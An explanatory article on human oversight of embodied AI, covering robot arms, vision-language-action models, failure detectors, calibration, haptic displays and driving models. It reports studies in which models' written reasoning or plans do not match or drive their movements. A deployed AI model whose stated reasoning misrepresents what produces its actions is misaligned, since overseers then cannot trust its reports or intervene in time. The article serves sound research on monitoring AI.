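# Human oversight of embodied AI whose internal state is opaque

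## What is an overseer unable to see in an embodied AI?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a physical or simulated body. Examples include warehouse arms, driverless cars, humanoid robots and characters in virtual worlds. Large neural networks trained on images, text and recorded movements now control many of these bodies. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that one of its models had run a humanoid robot on working lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, where it moved loose metal brackets from bins into trays. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports a 96% success rate in what the company called a pilot.

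The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of an AI system, in which one or more people monitor the system's behaviour and intervene when judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. People overseeing a robot have only a fraction of the relevant facts. Some of the missing facts are about the robot's surroundings, and others are about its internal state.

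### A warehouse arm and the person watching it

Suppose a robot arm moves mixed goods (shampoo, boxed toys, bags of rice) one at a time from a bin onto a conveyor belt. A person in another city watches over this arm and a few others, and can stop the arm, tell it to skip an item, or point to a different one.

Plus One Robotics, an American company, employs remote staff called crew chiefs who help warehouse robots. In the company's *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, one of them explains that a beep announces that a robot needs help, a still image appears on one monitor, and a second monitor shows live video from the warehouse. One crew chief can cover 20 or more robots. The software sends a request for help when its confidence in its reading of the scene falls below a threshold, according to Logistics Matters' *Supervised autonomy*. By the company's own figures in *From Human-in-the-Loop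 to AI-in-the-Loop*, a round trip takes about ten seconds on average, with about four for the image to reach the cloud and about six for the person to answer. Before the remote service existed, someone had to walk to the robot, which took minutes.

Crew chiefs mostly answer robots that ask. The harder cases are those in which the robot is wrong and does not ask.

### Three gaps

Consider three faults at the same bin.

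An overseer cannot see *unsensed* state, which is any fact about the world that no sensor records. For example, a bottle has cracked inside its carton, but the camera records an intact carton and no instrument at the bin can detect the leak. A better screen would not help the overseer, who needs another sensor or a person standing next to the bin. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists wear, contamination, occlusion and the presence of people among the things that typically stay hidden around robots and laboratory machines.

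Suppose a suction cup on the gripper has worn, and a pressure gauge registers the slow loss of vacuum. The robot logs the reading, but the overseer's screen shows only the camera picture. This is *unshown* state, which the machine has recorded but nobody has sent or displayed. The reason may be limited bandwidth, cost, or a designer's reasonable fear of cluttering the screen. In principle, this is the easiest gap to close because the data already exist.

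Finally, the arm sets off towards the wrong item. The instruction named the blue box, but the network has selected the box beside it. An engineer could copy every number responsible from the computer's memory, but generally could not say which of them stand for "the box on the left". This is *unread* state. "Unread" is safer than "unreadable" because *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that simple linear formulas can recover some facts about a robot's position and actions from a network's internal activity, though how well this works varies with the model, the dataset and the fact.

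Distinguishing these gaps helps avoid a common overstatement. Logistics Matters writes that the crew chief "senses exactly what the robot senses". Even if that were true, it would solve only the problem of unshown state. Neither the crew chief nor the robot would see the cracked bottle, and the crew chief still couldn't see how the network chose the wrong box.

### Why the newest robot controllers leave no plan to read

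A policy is the learned program that turns what a machine senses into what it does. For a robot arm it can be written

a = π(o, ℓ, q)

where o is the current camera images, ℓ the instruction in words, q the robot's measurements of its own joints and gripper, and a the next run of movements. Plus One's arms divide this work into stages: a vision system outlines the objects, and the company's own algorithms choose which to pick first. An engineer can inspect what passes between the stages. Assume that the arm in the example runs instead on a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements.

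Developers usually build such a model by taking a vision-language model, already trained on images and text, and training it further on recordings of robots at work. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) describes two ways to make the model output movements. Two early models, RT-2 and OpenVLA, divide the range of each number in a movement command into 256 bins and give each bin an entry in the model's vocabulary, so the network produces a movement the same way it produces a word. Other models, such as π0 and its successor π0.5, attach a smaller network called an action expert, which outputs continuous values.

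The action expert in π0.5 has about 300 million parameters, compared with roughly three billion in the part that handles images and language. It is trained by flow matching, which blends a recorded movement x₁ with random noise x₀ to give x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, for a random t between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the direction from noise to movement, x₁ − x₀, given the blend, the camera images and the text instruction. When the robot is operating, the network starts with pure noise and follows its own predicted directions until it reaches a usable movement, without producing any words along the way.

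SmolVLA, a compact model used as the baseline in *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (2026), outputs 50 future actions of seven numbers each: three shift the hand, three rotate it, and one sets the gripper. An engineer could plot those 350 numbers as a path and learn where the hand will be over the next couple of seconds. But the engineer could not tell from the path which item the movement is for, or what the arm will do if the item slips.

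An overseer cannot see what the model has worked out about a scene. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Action with Visual Primitives*, attribute this to the way the model maps its inputs directly to actions, which leaves its understanding of the scene embedded in raw internal features. An overseer also has no standing goal to look up. *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes current models as reactive, recomputing the same goals at every step instead of keeping a record of progress.

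Knowing what instruction an arm was given may not be enough for an overseer to know its goal. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten simulated tasks and altered the instructions given to two current models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. They then restored the original internal activity, layer by layer, to measure how much the wording had affected the predicted movement. Reversing a direction ("left" for "right") or deleting the instruction mattered a great deal, while naming an object that was not in the scene mattered comparatively little. The test used recordings rather than a moving robot, and it measured whether words influence movement, not whether the model understands them. Still, an arm told to fetch something absent from the bin might set off much as usual, and the overseer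 could not detect the mismatch from its movement.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that works out the steps of a task and hands the motor execution to a separate vision-language-action model. An overseer could read those steps, which helps, but the robot may not act on them. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of π0.5 adapted to first write out waypoints, each with a target position for the joints, a gripper setting and a duration. The researchers erased the target positions and kept everything else fixed, including the random noise. The movements changed by only 0.6% of the amount that a single fresh draw of noise would have caused, and the success rate did not drop. The action expert also had access to the images and the instruction, so training had never forced it to use the plan. The team built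 this version for the experiment, so the result does not describe π0.5 as released. After they redesigned the model to feed the target into every layer of the action expert, erasing the target lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points. A robot can therefore be built to use its written plan, but an overseer cannot tell that it does just because the plan is visible.

### Overseers and operators

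An overseer is a person or machine that watches an embodied AI and can intervene, but does not steer it from moment to moment. An operator steers it, either directly or by sharing control with the robot. Trade usage is looser; Logistics Matters, for example, calls the crew chief a "robot operator". Gaube and colleagues also separate those who carry out a task with an AI system from those who oversee it, but note that one person can hold both roles.

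Each time an operator moves the controls, they find out whether the robot's arm is responding as expected. An overseer who only watches doesn't get this feedback, and may have been looking at another robot seconds earlier. Much of the research on robot displays tested operators, so a signal that helped them may help an overseer less.

The overseer must notice that something may be wrong, understand what it is, decide whether to act, and intervene in time. At the bin, that could mean noticing that a carton is sagging under the gripper, working out that the suction is leaking, judging that a spill would be worse than a stop, and pressing the button before the arm swings over the belt. Gaube and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence as a loop, in which each intervention changes what there is to monitor next. They add that the overseer needs the authority and skill to act, and that some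 useful action has to be available at that moment. Watching passively for long periods also reduces attention, whatever the screen shows.

### A simple model of the signal

Let s be the full state of the machine and of the scene it acts in. The overseer never receives s. The overseer receives a signal

z = f(s)

and has to infer from z whatever matters about s. The rule f is the display, in a broad sense that includes the choice of sensors, the network connection, the screen and any sound or vibration. Because f discards most of s, different states can give the same signal. If a sound suction cup and a leaking one produce the same picture, then f(s₁) = f(s₂), and no amount of care on the overseer's part will tell them apart. The general name for this condition is partial observability.

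Unsensed state is never an input to the computation of z. Unshown state is available to f, but f leaves it out of z. Unread state could be passed through to z, but the overseer would learn nothing from several thousand unlabelled numbers.

A design is good if the signal z lets the overseer intervene when intervening helps. The signal doesn't have to show everything. If the AI should stop for both a leaking cup and a porous carton, the display can merge the two cases without harm. But the signal must be timely and understandable as well as accurate.

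Two numbers measure how well an overseer does with a given display. Both come from signal detection theory, the framework that Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring:

- hit rate = the share of cases where intervening would help in which the overseer does intervene, in time
- false alarm rate = the share of cases where intervening would not help in which the overseer intervenes anyway

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the arm makes 1,000 picks with the 96% success rate of the Mercedes-Benz pilot, and that a timely stop would have prevented all 40 failures. The overseer stops 32 of those, a hit rate of 80%, and also stops 48 of the 960 sound picks, a false alarm rate of 5%. Even at these rates, 48 of the 80 stops were needless, because sound picks greatly outnumber bad ones.

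Neither the hit rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone, since an overseer who halts every pick has a rate of 100% on both. Changing the confidence threshold at which a robot calls for help usually moves both rates in the same direction. A robot that calls more often catches more of its own errors, but it also takes up more of the crew chief's time with unnecessary calls.

### What a body changes

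People oversee software agents too, and many of the same gaps appear there. A body makes three of the difficulties worse.

The most obvious difference is in undoing actions. A programmer who reviews an AI's code can compare versions, run tests and often restore the old file. Some software actions, such as sending a message, are also irreversible, but restoring a saved state is at least a routine option in software. Zhu and Cai observe that it has no general physical counterpart. Liquids spill and parts wear. They conclude that when a system asks a person only after an irreversible act, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

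The overseer also has little time to act. Guo and colleagues measured about 0.16 seconds for π0.5 to compute a run of movements. Plus One's ten-second round trip is adequate for an arm that has stopped to wait, since the delay only reduces throughput. But if an arm is moving towards the wrong box without having flagged a problem, ten seconds is long enough to compute about sixty new runs of movement, and the box is on the belt before the overseer's click arrives. With that delay, an overseer can prevent an unflagged error only if the signal comes before the movement, or if something on site halts the arm first.

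A camera also flattens the three-dimensional bin, because each pixel records only the first surface along its line of sight. The policies that Wulff and Cangelosi studied work from two views, one from the wrist and one of the table. A remote overseer may get a single still, some seconds old, in which the gripper hides the item it is about to close on. The overseer may have to guess whether the fingers are in front of the carton or already around it, and whether a stop would prevent a fall or cause one depends on where they are.

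## What can the machine reveal about its own state?

A display can show only what someone has extracted from the machine. The command sent to the motors is the easiest to extract. Researchers have also tried to recover the robot's goal, its uncertainty, its internal activity, its reasons in words, and its prediction of what will happen next. Most of their experiments tested these signals without an overseer using them. SPIRIT is the exception, as its participants were operators.

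### The command sent to the motors

The command is the most trustworthy signal because it is what the motors receive. But the robot may not follow the whole path shown on the overseer's screen. A policy that outputs 50 movements at a time may execute only some of them before it discards the rest and computes new ones from fresh camera images.

In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) make use of the discarded part by comparing it with the start of the next run, which covers the same moments. When π0.5 was succeeding at a task with blocks, the old and new paths for the robot's hand mostly coincided, but in a failed attempt they diverged. The team's score, action chunk consistency, is the average gap between the two paths divided by the arm's speed, since a gap of a centimetre matters more in slow, precise work. They smooth it over time because an occasional change of plan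 is normal. The score takes very little computation, but it would miss an arm that heads steadily towards the wrong box, because the old and new paths would still match.

A held handle can convey the command by touch, which is the subject of the next section.

### The goal

Researchers have to infer the goal of a vision-language-action model, and one method is to interrupt its calculation. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) runs the internal activity after each layer through the model's own output stage, which gives the movement the model would output if the calculation stopped there. It repeats this with different instructions while holding the images, the robot's state and the random noise fixed. If the movement changes, the instruction is having an effect at that layer.

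As the title warns, a network can encode a fact that has no control over what the robot does. Wulff and Cangelosi's tests are consistent with this, since naming an absent object made comparatively little difference to the movement. An engineer who decoded "blue box" from the network's activity would know that the network had encoded the words, but not whether the arm was moving towards the box.

### Confidence and calibration

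A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the robot turns out to be right:

P(success | confidence = c) = c

Suppose a robot arm makes 1,000 picks and assigns 95% confidence to 800 of them and 60% to the other 200.

| Stated confidence | Picks | Successes, calibrated arm | Successes, overconfident arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 | 720 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 100 |

The overconfident arm succeeds on 90% of the picks in the top row and 50% of those in the bottom row, so its confidence figures are five and ten points too high. Its expected calibration error is the weighted average of these gaps, 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 points.

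An overseer needs more than good calibration to decide which picks to check. An arm that reported 88% confidence in every pick and succeeded on 88% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be the same for the failures as for the successes.

Suppose the overseer checks all 200 of the calibrated arm's low-confidence picks and prevents the 80 failures among them. That leaves 40 failures, as many as an arm with a 96% success rate and no confidence figure would leave. The calibrated arm makes three times as many errors, but the overseer can make up the difference if there is time for 200 checks.

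### SPIRIT: handing over control when perception is unsure

Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRIT*, built a robot around this trade. Most of the team works at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. Their robot arm hangs on a cable-suspended platform that steadies itself with propellers, and its jobs include closing an industrial valve. The operator steers from elsewhere by moving a second arm, which feeds forces back to the hand. Meanwhile a neural network matches a 3D scan of the surroundings against a digital model of the site to work out where the valve is. The force command sent to the robot is a blend:

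F = αF_h + (1 − α)F_a

F_h comes from the operator's movements, and F_a pulls the arm towards the place where the network has located the valve. The network's estimate comes with a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far off the position and orientation might be. The rule for sharing control is

α = 1 if tr(Σ) > β, otherwise α = ½

where tr(Σ) adds up the variances and β is the highest uncertainty the team saw under normal conditions. Below the threshold, the operator and the automatic guidance have equal weight. Above it, the guidance switches off and the operator has full control. A headset displays α and the uncertainty, and a foot pedal lets the operator change the balance by hand.

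To compute Σ, the team use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that compares each new input with the training data:

Σ = k(x,x) − k(x,X)[K + σI]⁻¹k(X,x) + σI

The first term is the uncertainty the system would have if it had learned nothing. The second subtracts the amount by which the training scans X reduce uncertainty about the new scan x, so uncertainty stays high for a scan unlike any of them. K holds the similarities among the training scans, and σ stands for noise.

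Fifteen people with little or no experience of remote operation tried to grasp the valve. All 15 succeeded with SPIRIT, taking 62 seconds on average. With an ordinary video link, 13 succeeded and the average was 160 seconds. When the researchers then made the perception fail, all 15 still succeeded with SPIRIT, compared with six using a version that kept its guidance on despite the failure.

That second comparison somewhat overstates how well the system works. To protect the hardware, the team simulated a perception failure by shaking the guiding force back and forth ten times a second with an amplitude of 10 cm, which would be obvious to anyone. A valve position that was consistently wrong by a few centimetres, with a low Σ, would be a harder test.

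Lee and colleagues wanted a perception system whose uncertainty rises with its errors, rather than the most accurate one, so that bad guidance switches off and a person finishes the job. They compare it with Minerva, a tour-guide robot that covered more than 44 km in a Smithsonian museum in 1998 by tracking its uncertainty about its own location. The approach depends on a competent fallback, and the team concede that SPIRIT can't guarantee the task will be completed if remote control alone is inadequate. SPIRIT's operator already has a hand on the controls, but each handover would be much more demanding for someone overseeing 20 robots. Σ also describes only where things are. A person chooses the goal in SPIRIT, so the system never has to report uncertainty about it.

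### Failure detectors that read the network's activity

A vision-language-action model that outputs movements as vocabulary entries assigns a probability to each entry, but these probabilities are a poor measure of confidence. *SAFE* (2025) compares them with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activity of the network's final layer.

The researchers ran robot policies many times, in simulation and on a real arm, and labelled each whole run a success or a failure. Nobody had to mark the moment when things went wrong. In the simpler version of the probe, a small network g converts the activity e at each step into a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total:

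s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Here σ is the function that maps any number into that range. The idea came from a plot of π0-FAST's activity on ten simulated tasks (π0-FAST is a variant of π0). When runs went badly, the activity drifted into the same region, the "failure zone", regardless of the task.

The test was whether a probe trained on some tasks would work on others. The measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. Averaged over the simulated benchmarks, the probe scored 81% on familiar tasks and 78% on unseen ones. The methods based on output probabilities scored between 54% and 62% on unseen tasks. At 78%, the probe still ranks about one pair in five the wrong way round. For π0-FAST, a method that samples ten movements at a time and compares successive plans did slightly better than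 the probe on unseen tasks, but the extra sampling more than doubles the model's response time, while the probe adds less than a millisecond.

An alarm also needs a threshold. *SAFE* uses conformal prediction, which sets a band around the scores of known successful runs so that the scores of a new successful run leave the band with probability at most α. With α = 0.05, no more than 5% of successful runs should trigger a false alarm. This guarantee depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs, which is doubtful for an unseen task.

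On a real arm, the probe flagged failures after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. That is useful when the arm might otherwise sit stuck for minutes, but it is too late to prevent a bottle from being dropped.

*SAFE* also needs recordings of failures, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. The detector of Seligmann and colleagues needs none. It measures how far the final-layer activity f lies from what is normal in the training data:

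D² = (f − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(f − μ)

where μ and C are the mean and covariance of that activity. Since π0.5 starts each calculation from random noise, the team feed the detector the same noise every time, so that only the scene can change the result. An alarm sounds if either this distance or the consistency score passes its threshold.

The tests of the combined detector covered six real tasks for which the policies had been fine-tuned, so the results don't show how well it works on unseen tasks. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. With a model called X-VLA, the detector scored 1.00 on a kitchen task and 0.91 on a drawer task. With π0.5, it scored 0.68 on the drawer task and 0.63 on one with cups. Combining the two signals sometimes made detection worse. For π0.5 on the blocks task, the consistency score alone reached 0.95, while the combination reached 0.81.

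Both detectors give the overseer a failure score that rises when they detect a problem, but no information about what is going wrong. A later section discusses whether a good failure score leads to good interventions.

### Written reasoning

Some policies write text before they act, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk". *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between functional and faithful reasoning. Reasoning is functional if writing it improves performance, and faithful if it reflects the process that produces the action. Text can therefore help during training but may not show an overseer why the car braked.

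A robot may write a correct plan and then do something else. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to write its next step in words. On familiar tasks the written plans were always right, and most failures occurred because the arm's movements didn't follow them, such as when it grasped the cream cheese although the plan was to grasp the soup.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning drives its movement by changing the text, holding everything else fixed and checking whether the movement changes. *Fast ECoT* (2025) cuts the reasoning short after each step and measures how far the action shifts. In driving, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the reasoning barely affected planning scores, while removing the car's own motion data and navigation information caused large drops, and concludes that the reasoning is a byproduct.

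In later tests, the effect of a model's written reasoning on its driving varied by model. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four driving models, subtracting the effect of a harmless paraphrase each time. For AutoVLA, deleting the text moved the planned path by 0.45 m on average, while substituting a decision from another scene moved it by about 1 cm. AutoVLA's path therefore depends on text being present, but not much on what the text means. For Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, deleting the text did almost nothing, but rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.64 m, which is still only a fifth of the change from blanking the cameras.

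When AutoVLA's unedited text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5, the text and path matched in 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because a small move to the left on a road that bends right would count as one. But Alpamayo's median endpoints for "left" and "right" were only 1 cm apart.

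Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found a similar split in a driving simulator. Of the three models tested, ORION's text best matched its speed changes. The team took a piece of ORION's reasoning that had preceded braking and inserted it elsewhere, which shortened the predicted path by 0.44 m. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened the path equally, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by nearly twice as much. With Alpamayo 1.5, inserting text about a car ahead when the road was empty made the vehicle travel 20 m less in about six seconds. The simulator's images were unlike Alpamayo's training data, which probably weakened its vision and gave the text more influence, so the team treат these effect sizes as upper bounds.

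An overseer who only reads the text needs it to match the car's movement, and AutoVLA's text usually does. An overseer who wants to correct the car by editing the text needs the text to cause the movement, and Alpamayo 1.5 is the better candidate for that. Without that causal link, the text and the path may agree only because both derive from the same images, and nothing ensures that they will agree in an unfamiliar scene.

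An overseer most needs the explanation in unusual scenes. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's text was appropriate to the hazard in 17% of cases and its path in 15%, but both were appropriate in under 5%. In one scene, the text called for yielding to a cyclist, but the car steered without slowing down. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found no correlation across models between correctly answering questions about causes and planning accurate paths.

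If reasoning text does drive movement, correcting it should improve behaviour. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to predict partway through whether reasoning would be correct, and to steer the choice of words if it predicted an error. With Alpamayo 1.5, the share of correct reasoning rose from 76% to 90%. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The corrected text also contained more than twice as many statements about braking, so some of the gain may come simply from more caution.

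The same treatment made a simulated robot arm running a policy called DeepThinkVLA more accurate in its statements about whether it was holding an object, from 69% to 90%, but its success rate stayed at about 78%. After text announcing a grasp or a release, the gripper moved accordingly within the next ten steps only 9% of the time, and in 76% of cases it hardly moved. Some announcements may have come early, while the arm was still approaching, but that can't explain why the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened after an announced release.

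Yet reasoning text can steer this same policy. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave DeepThinkVLA instructions that named the wrong object, in a scene where ten different tasks were possible. They then inserted the reasoning that the correct instruction would have produced. Success rose by 47.8 percentage points but remained 38 points below normal. The two results would be consistent if text matters mainly when no other input identifies the goal. Karnik and colleagues gave the policy the correct instruction, and replacing its reasoning with gibberish made no measurable difference. In the experiments by Trinh and colleagues, only the inserted text named the right goal.

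Developers can strengthen the link between a model's reasoning text and its actions. Nguyen and colleagues measured effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo 1.5's predecessor. They credit reinforcement learning for the improvement, although the newer model also had a stronger base and more training data. *ARC* (2026) reports that the part of a robot model that produces movements attends little to ordinary reasoning text, but attends more when the training text ties each action to its cause and intended effect. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model for keeping scene, text and path consistent. On German roads, 61% of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, but its average path error was about 15 cm larger. They point out that a model can pass every consistency check and still compute its path without using the text.

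### Predicted images

A picture of the expected future could expose a wrong goal more directly than a path, because it might show which box ends up in the gripper. Some policies produce such pictures. CoT-VLA generates future camera frames as its intermediate reasoning, and GR-1, GR-2 and DreamZero model future images or video together with the robot's actions.

Many policies that learn to predict the future, however, give an operator no forecast to view. In *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) devoted half of a fixed training budget to predicting what the cameras would record a few steps later. This raised success on a simulated benchmark from 96.5% to as much as 98.2%. The predictions were compressed visual features, and the model decodes only the movement when the robot is running.

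Even if a predicted frame were shown on screen, the robot might not act on it, which is also a concern with written reasoning. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, for example, π0.5 ignored its own written waypoints. Researchers could test this by swapping in a different frame and seeing whether the arm moves differently, as they have done with text.

### What deployed robots already have

Every working robot generates motor commands, whether or not anyone displays them. Confidence thresholds are also in commercial use, for example at Plus One Robotics, but the confidence figure there gives little indication of whether the arm has chosen the right item.

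SPIRIT has run on mock-ups of industrial pipes and for five days in public at a trade fair, but not at a working refinery. The failure detectors have run on real robot arms in laboratories. The driving models that write out their reasoning are available to download, and the tests above ran them on recorded drives and in simulators. The evidence on robot arms that write out their reasoning comes from simulation. Predicted images remain a research tool, and in the policies that Shen and colleagues tested on real arms, the prediction was switched off before the robot moved.

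## Can an overseer feel what the machine is doing?

An overseer may be watching several screens while barely using their sense of touch. Engineers have tried to convey a machine's state by touch, using moving handles, wristbands and inflatable sleeves. Most of the people who tested these displays were operators. In one University of Michigan experiment with overseers, feeling the machine's commands had a small and uncertain benefit.

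### From a camera to the skin

Sensory substitution uses one sense to convey information that normally arrives through another. Paul Bach-y-Rita popularised it in 1969 with a device for blind people. *How much spatial information is lost in the sensory substitution process?* (Richardson, Thar and colleagues) describes how a television camera drove a grid of vibrating solenoids in the back of a dentist's chair. The grid matched the layout of the camera's pixels, so the person in the chair felt the picture on their back. *Seeing with the Hands* (Teng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after extensive training, users could follow the movements of people and objects. Bach-y-Rita's group later moved the picture to the tongue, using a 12 × 12 grid of electrodes. Teng and colleagues' device sends the view from a wrist-mounted camera to a 5 × 6 grid on the back of the hand.

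Designing such a device takes four steps. The VibroVision, a vest that Richardson and colleagues tested, is a good example:

1. Choose a variable. The vest conveys distance, which a 3D camera on the chest measures at 16 × 8 points.
2. Encode it. The closer the surface at a given point, the stronger the vibration, on a linear scale that starts at two metres.
3. Deliver it to the skin. The vest has 128 small motors in a grid over the abdomen, one for each point of the picture.
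4. Train the user, who has to learn to interpret patches of vibration as objects in front of them.

The same steps would work for the warehouse arm with the worn suction cup. The variable could be the vacuum pressure, which the robot logs but the overseer's screen doesn't show. A wristband could squeeze firmly while the seal holds and loosen as it leaks, and an overseer might learn to interpret this signal in minutes. Touch can't convey what the robot doesn't sense, such as the cracked bottle, or make unread state easier to interpret.

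Teng and colleagues distinguish sensory substitution, in which the user feels the surroundings and makes the judgement, from haptic guidance, in which vibrations steer the user's hand towards an object. Guidance requires a computer that has already identified the right object and is tracking it. A designer of displays for overseers faces the same choice. The wristband could convey the vacuum pressure and leave the overseer to decide whether the seal is failing, or it could buzz when the software decides that it is. The buzz is easier to interpret, but it passes on any mistake the software makes.

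### How much the skin can take in

Richardson and colleagues measured how much information people lose when they feel a picture instead of seeing it. They gave 22 sighted people, none of whom had used such a device, the same 16 × 8 depth map in different forms, and asked which of two objects 1.2 metres away was higher or nearer. When participants saw the map as patches of light, they could distinguish heights one degree apart and distances 2 cm apart. When they felt it through the vest, they needed differences of 21 degrees and 29 cm. Results for sound fell in between. Every version had the same low resolution, so that can't explain the gap.

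The result for vision is finer than the map's resolution of nearly six degrees per row. Participants achieved this by moving the sensor and noticing how the picture changed. An overseer who can't move the robot's camera would lose that advantage, whichever sense they used.

How much detail a person can feel depends on where on the body the display sits. Young adults can distinguish two points about 2 cm apart on the abdomen. *The Missing Touch* (Kota, Reardon and Colgate, 2026) puts the figure for the fingertip at roughly 2 mm. Adding points to a display doesn't necessarily add detail. A successor to the tongue display increased the grid from 12 × 12 to 20 × 20, but Richardson and colleagues found no recorded gain in acuity.

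A designer can also vary the strength of a signal, but people distinguish only a limited number of levels. Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022), in *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, tested this with an inflatable plastic sleeve. Ten people felt pairs of pressures without seeing the sleeve and picked the higher one. From a reference of 2 psi, they needed an average increase of 0.228 psi to pick correctly three times out of four, which is 11.4% of the reference. If that proportion holds across the sleeve's working range of 1 to 3 psi, the number of distinguishable steps is

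n = ln(3/1) / ln(1.114) ≈ 10

For the least sensitive participants, who needed an increase of about 22%, the same calculation gives five. Even these numbers are probably too high for oversight, because participants could take their time comparing two pressures, whereas an overseer would usually feel only one. In a repeat of the test, participants spent 25 seconds on each pair, and the average threshold was 15.5%.

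Delay depends on the hardware. The sleeve takes 0.86 seconds to inflate, long enough for π0.5 to compute five new runs of movement. The vibration motors in *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation* (Huang, Aseeri and colleagues, 2026) reach full strength in about 12 milliseconds. Training time depends more on what the signal has to convey. Bach-y-Rita's users needed extensive practice to perceive a scene, while Huang and colleagues' participants practised for two or three minutes with each set of simple signals before the test.

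### Feeling the machine's command

Drivers rarely get carsick, even when their passengers do, because they can anticipate each turn. An operator has a similar advantage over an overseer. The operator's brain keeps a record of the command it sent to the hand, and the felt position of the hand confirms it. The overseer sees only the result. *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) proposes giving the overseer a copy of the command through a handle that moves by itself. The overseer rests a hand on the handle and lets it move, but can't use it to steer.

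The argument for why this should help starts with a machine that is trying to keep its output y on a moving target r. An overseer can see y but doesn't know which target the machine is following. In the simplest case, the machine's command u is proportional to the gap it is trying to close:

u = K(r − y)

where K, the gain, is how strongly the machine reacts to a given gap. Rearranging gives

r = u/K + y

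Someone who has both u and y can therefore work out the target while the machine is still far from it. Without u, the best guess is y, which is right only once the machine has reached the target.

Real controllers react late. If the reaction takes τ seconds, the command at time t depends on the gap a moment earlier. Writing e(t) for the gap r(t) − y(t), the command is u(t) = K·e(t − τ), and the overseer's errors are:

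- using y alone: r(t) − y(t) = e(t)
- using u/K + y: r(t) − [y(t) + e(t − τ)] = e(t) − e(t − τ)

Using the command reduces the overseer's error from the whole gap to the change in the gap over the last τ seconds. Gilbert and colleagues simulated this with a delay of 0.14 seconds, which is typical for a person doing a tracking task. The average error was 0.66 using y alone and 0.46 using u/K + y, a 30% reduction.

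In both the simulation and the experiment, the command u sets the speed of the output, so the overseer could in principle already see u as the speed of the cursor on the screen. The handle only made it easier to perceive. Feeling the commands might help an overseer more with a heavy vehicle or a slow arm, whose movement lags well behind the commands.

Ten people aged 20 to 26 took part. Each watched a cursor and three coloured targets that moved in random-looking ways, and pressed a key to show which target the cursor was following. The "machine" was a person at a neighbouring station, who moved the cursor with a handle and could see only the target they had to follow. Occasionally that target switched from one path to another when the two paths crossed at similar speeds, so the switch caused no sudden jump. Before the test, participants practised at both stations to learn how the handle's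 movements related to the cursor's.

The 90-second trials came in three versions. In one, the participant had only the screen. In another, a metal bar joined the operator's handle to a second handle in front of the participant, who watched it move but didn't touch it. In the third, the participant rested a hand on the moving handle. All participants wore headphones playing white noise so they couldn't hear the operator's handle.

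| Copy of the command | Time with the correct target selected | Delay after a switch | Operator's tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 s | 1.15 |
| Visible | 84.7% | 0.56 s | 1.57 |
| Felt | 88.3% | 0.49 s | 1.45 |

The felt copy had the best accuracy and the shortest delay, but Gilbert and colleagues report only one significant difference, which is in accuracy between the felt and visible copies. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that feeling the command is better than having no copy. Accuracy in those two conditions differed by 1.7 percentage points, or about a second and a half of each trial.

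The comparison also depends on how well the operator tracked the target, because poor tracking makes the target harder for the overseer to identify. The bar added weight to the operator's handle, and a participant's resting hand added some resistance, so tracking was worse in both conditions that used the bar. Since the felt copy did better than no copy despite the worse tracking, its true benefit may be larger than 1.7 points. But tracking was worst with the visible copy, which may partly explain the one significant result. Gilbert and colleagues planned to replace the person with a motor and expected stronger effects.

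The comparison also put the visible copy at a disadvantage, because participants had to divide their attention between the handle and the cursor. They reported either ignoring the handle or finding it distracting. An arrow attached to the cursor would have allowed a fairer test of whether touch works better than sight.

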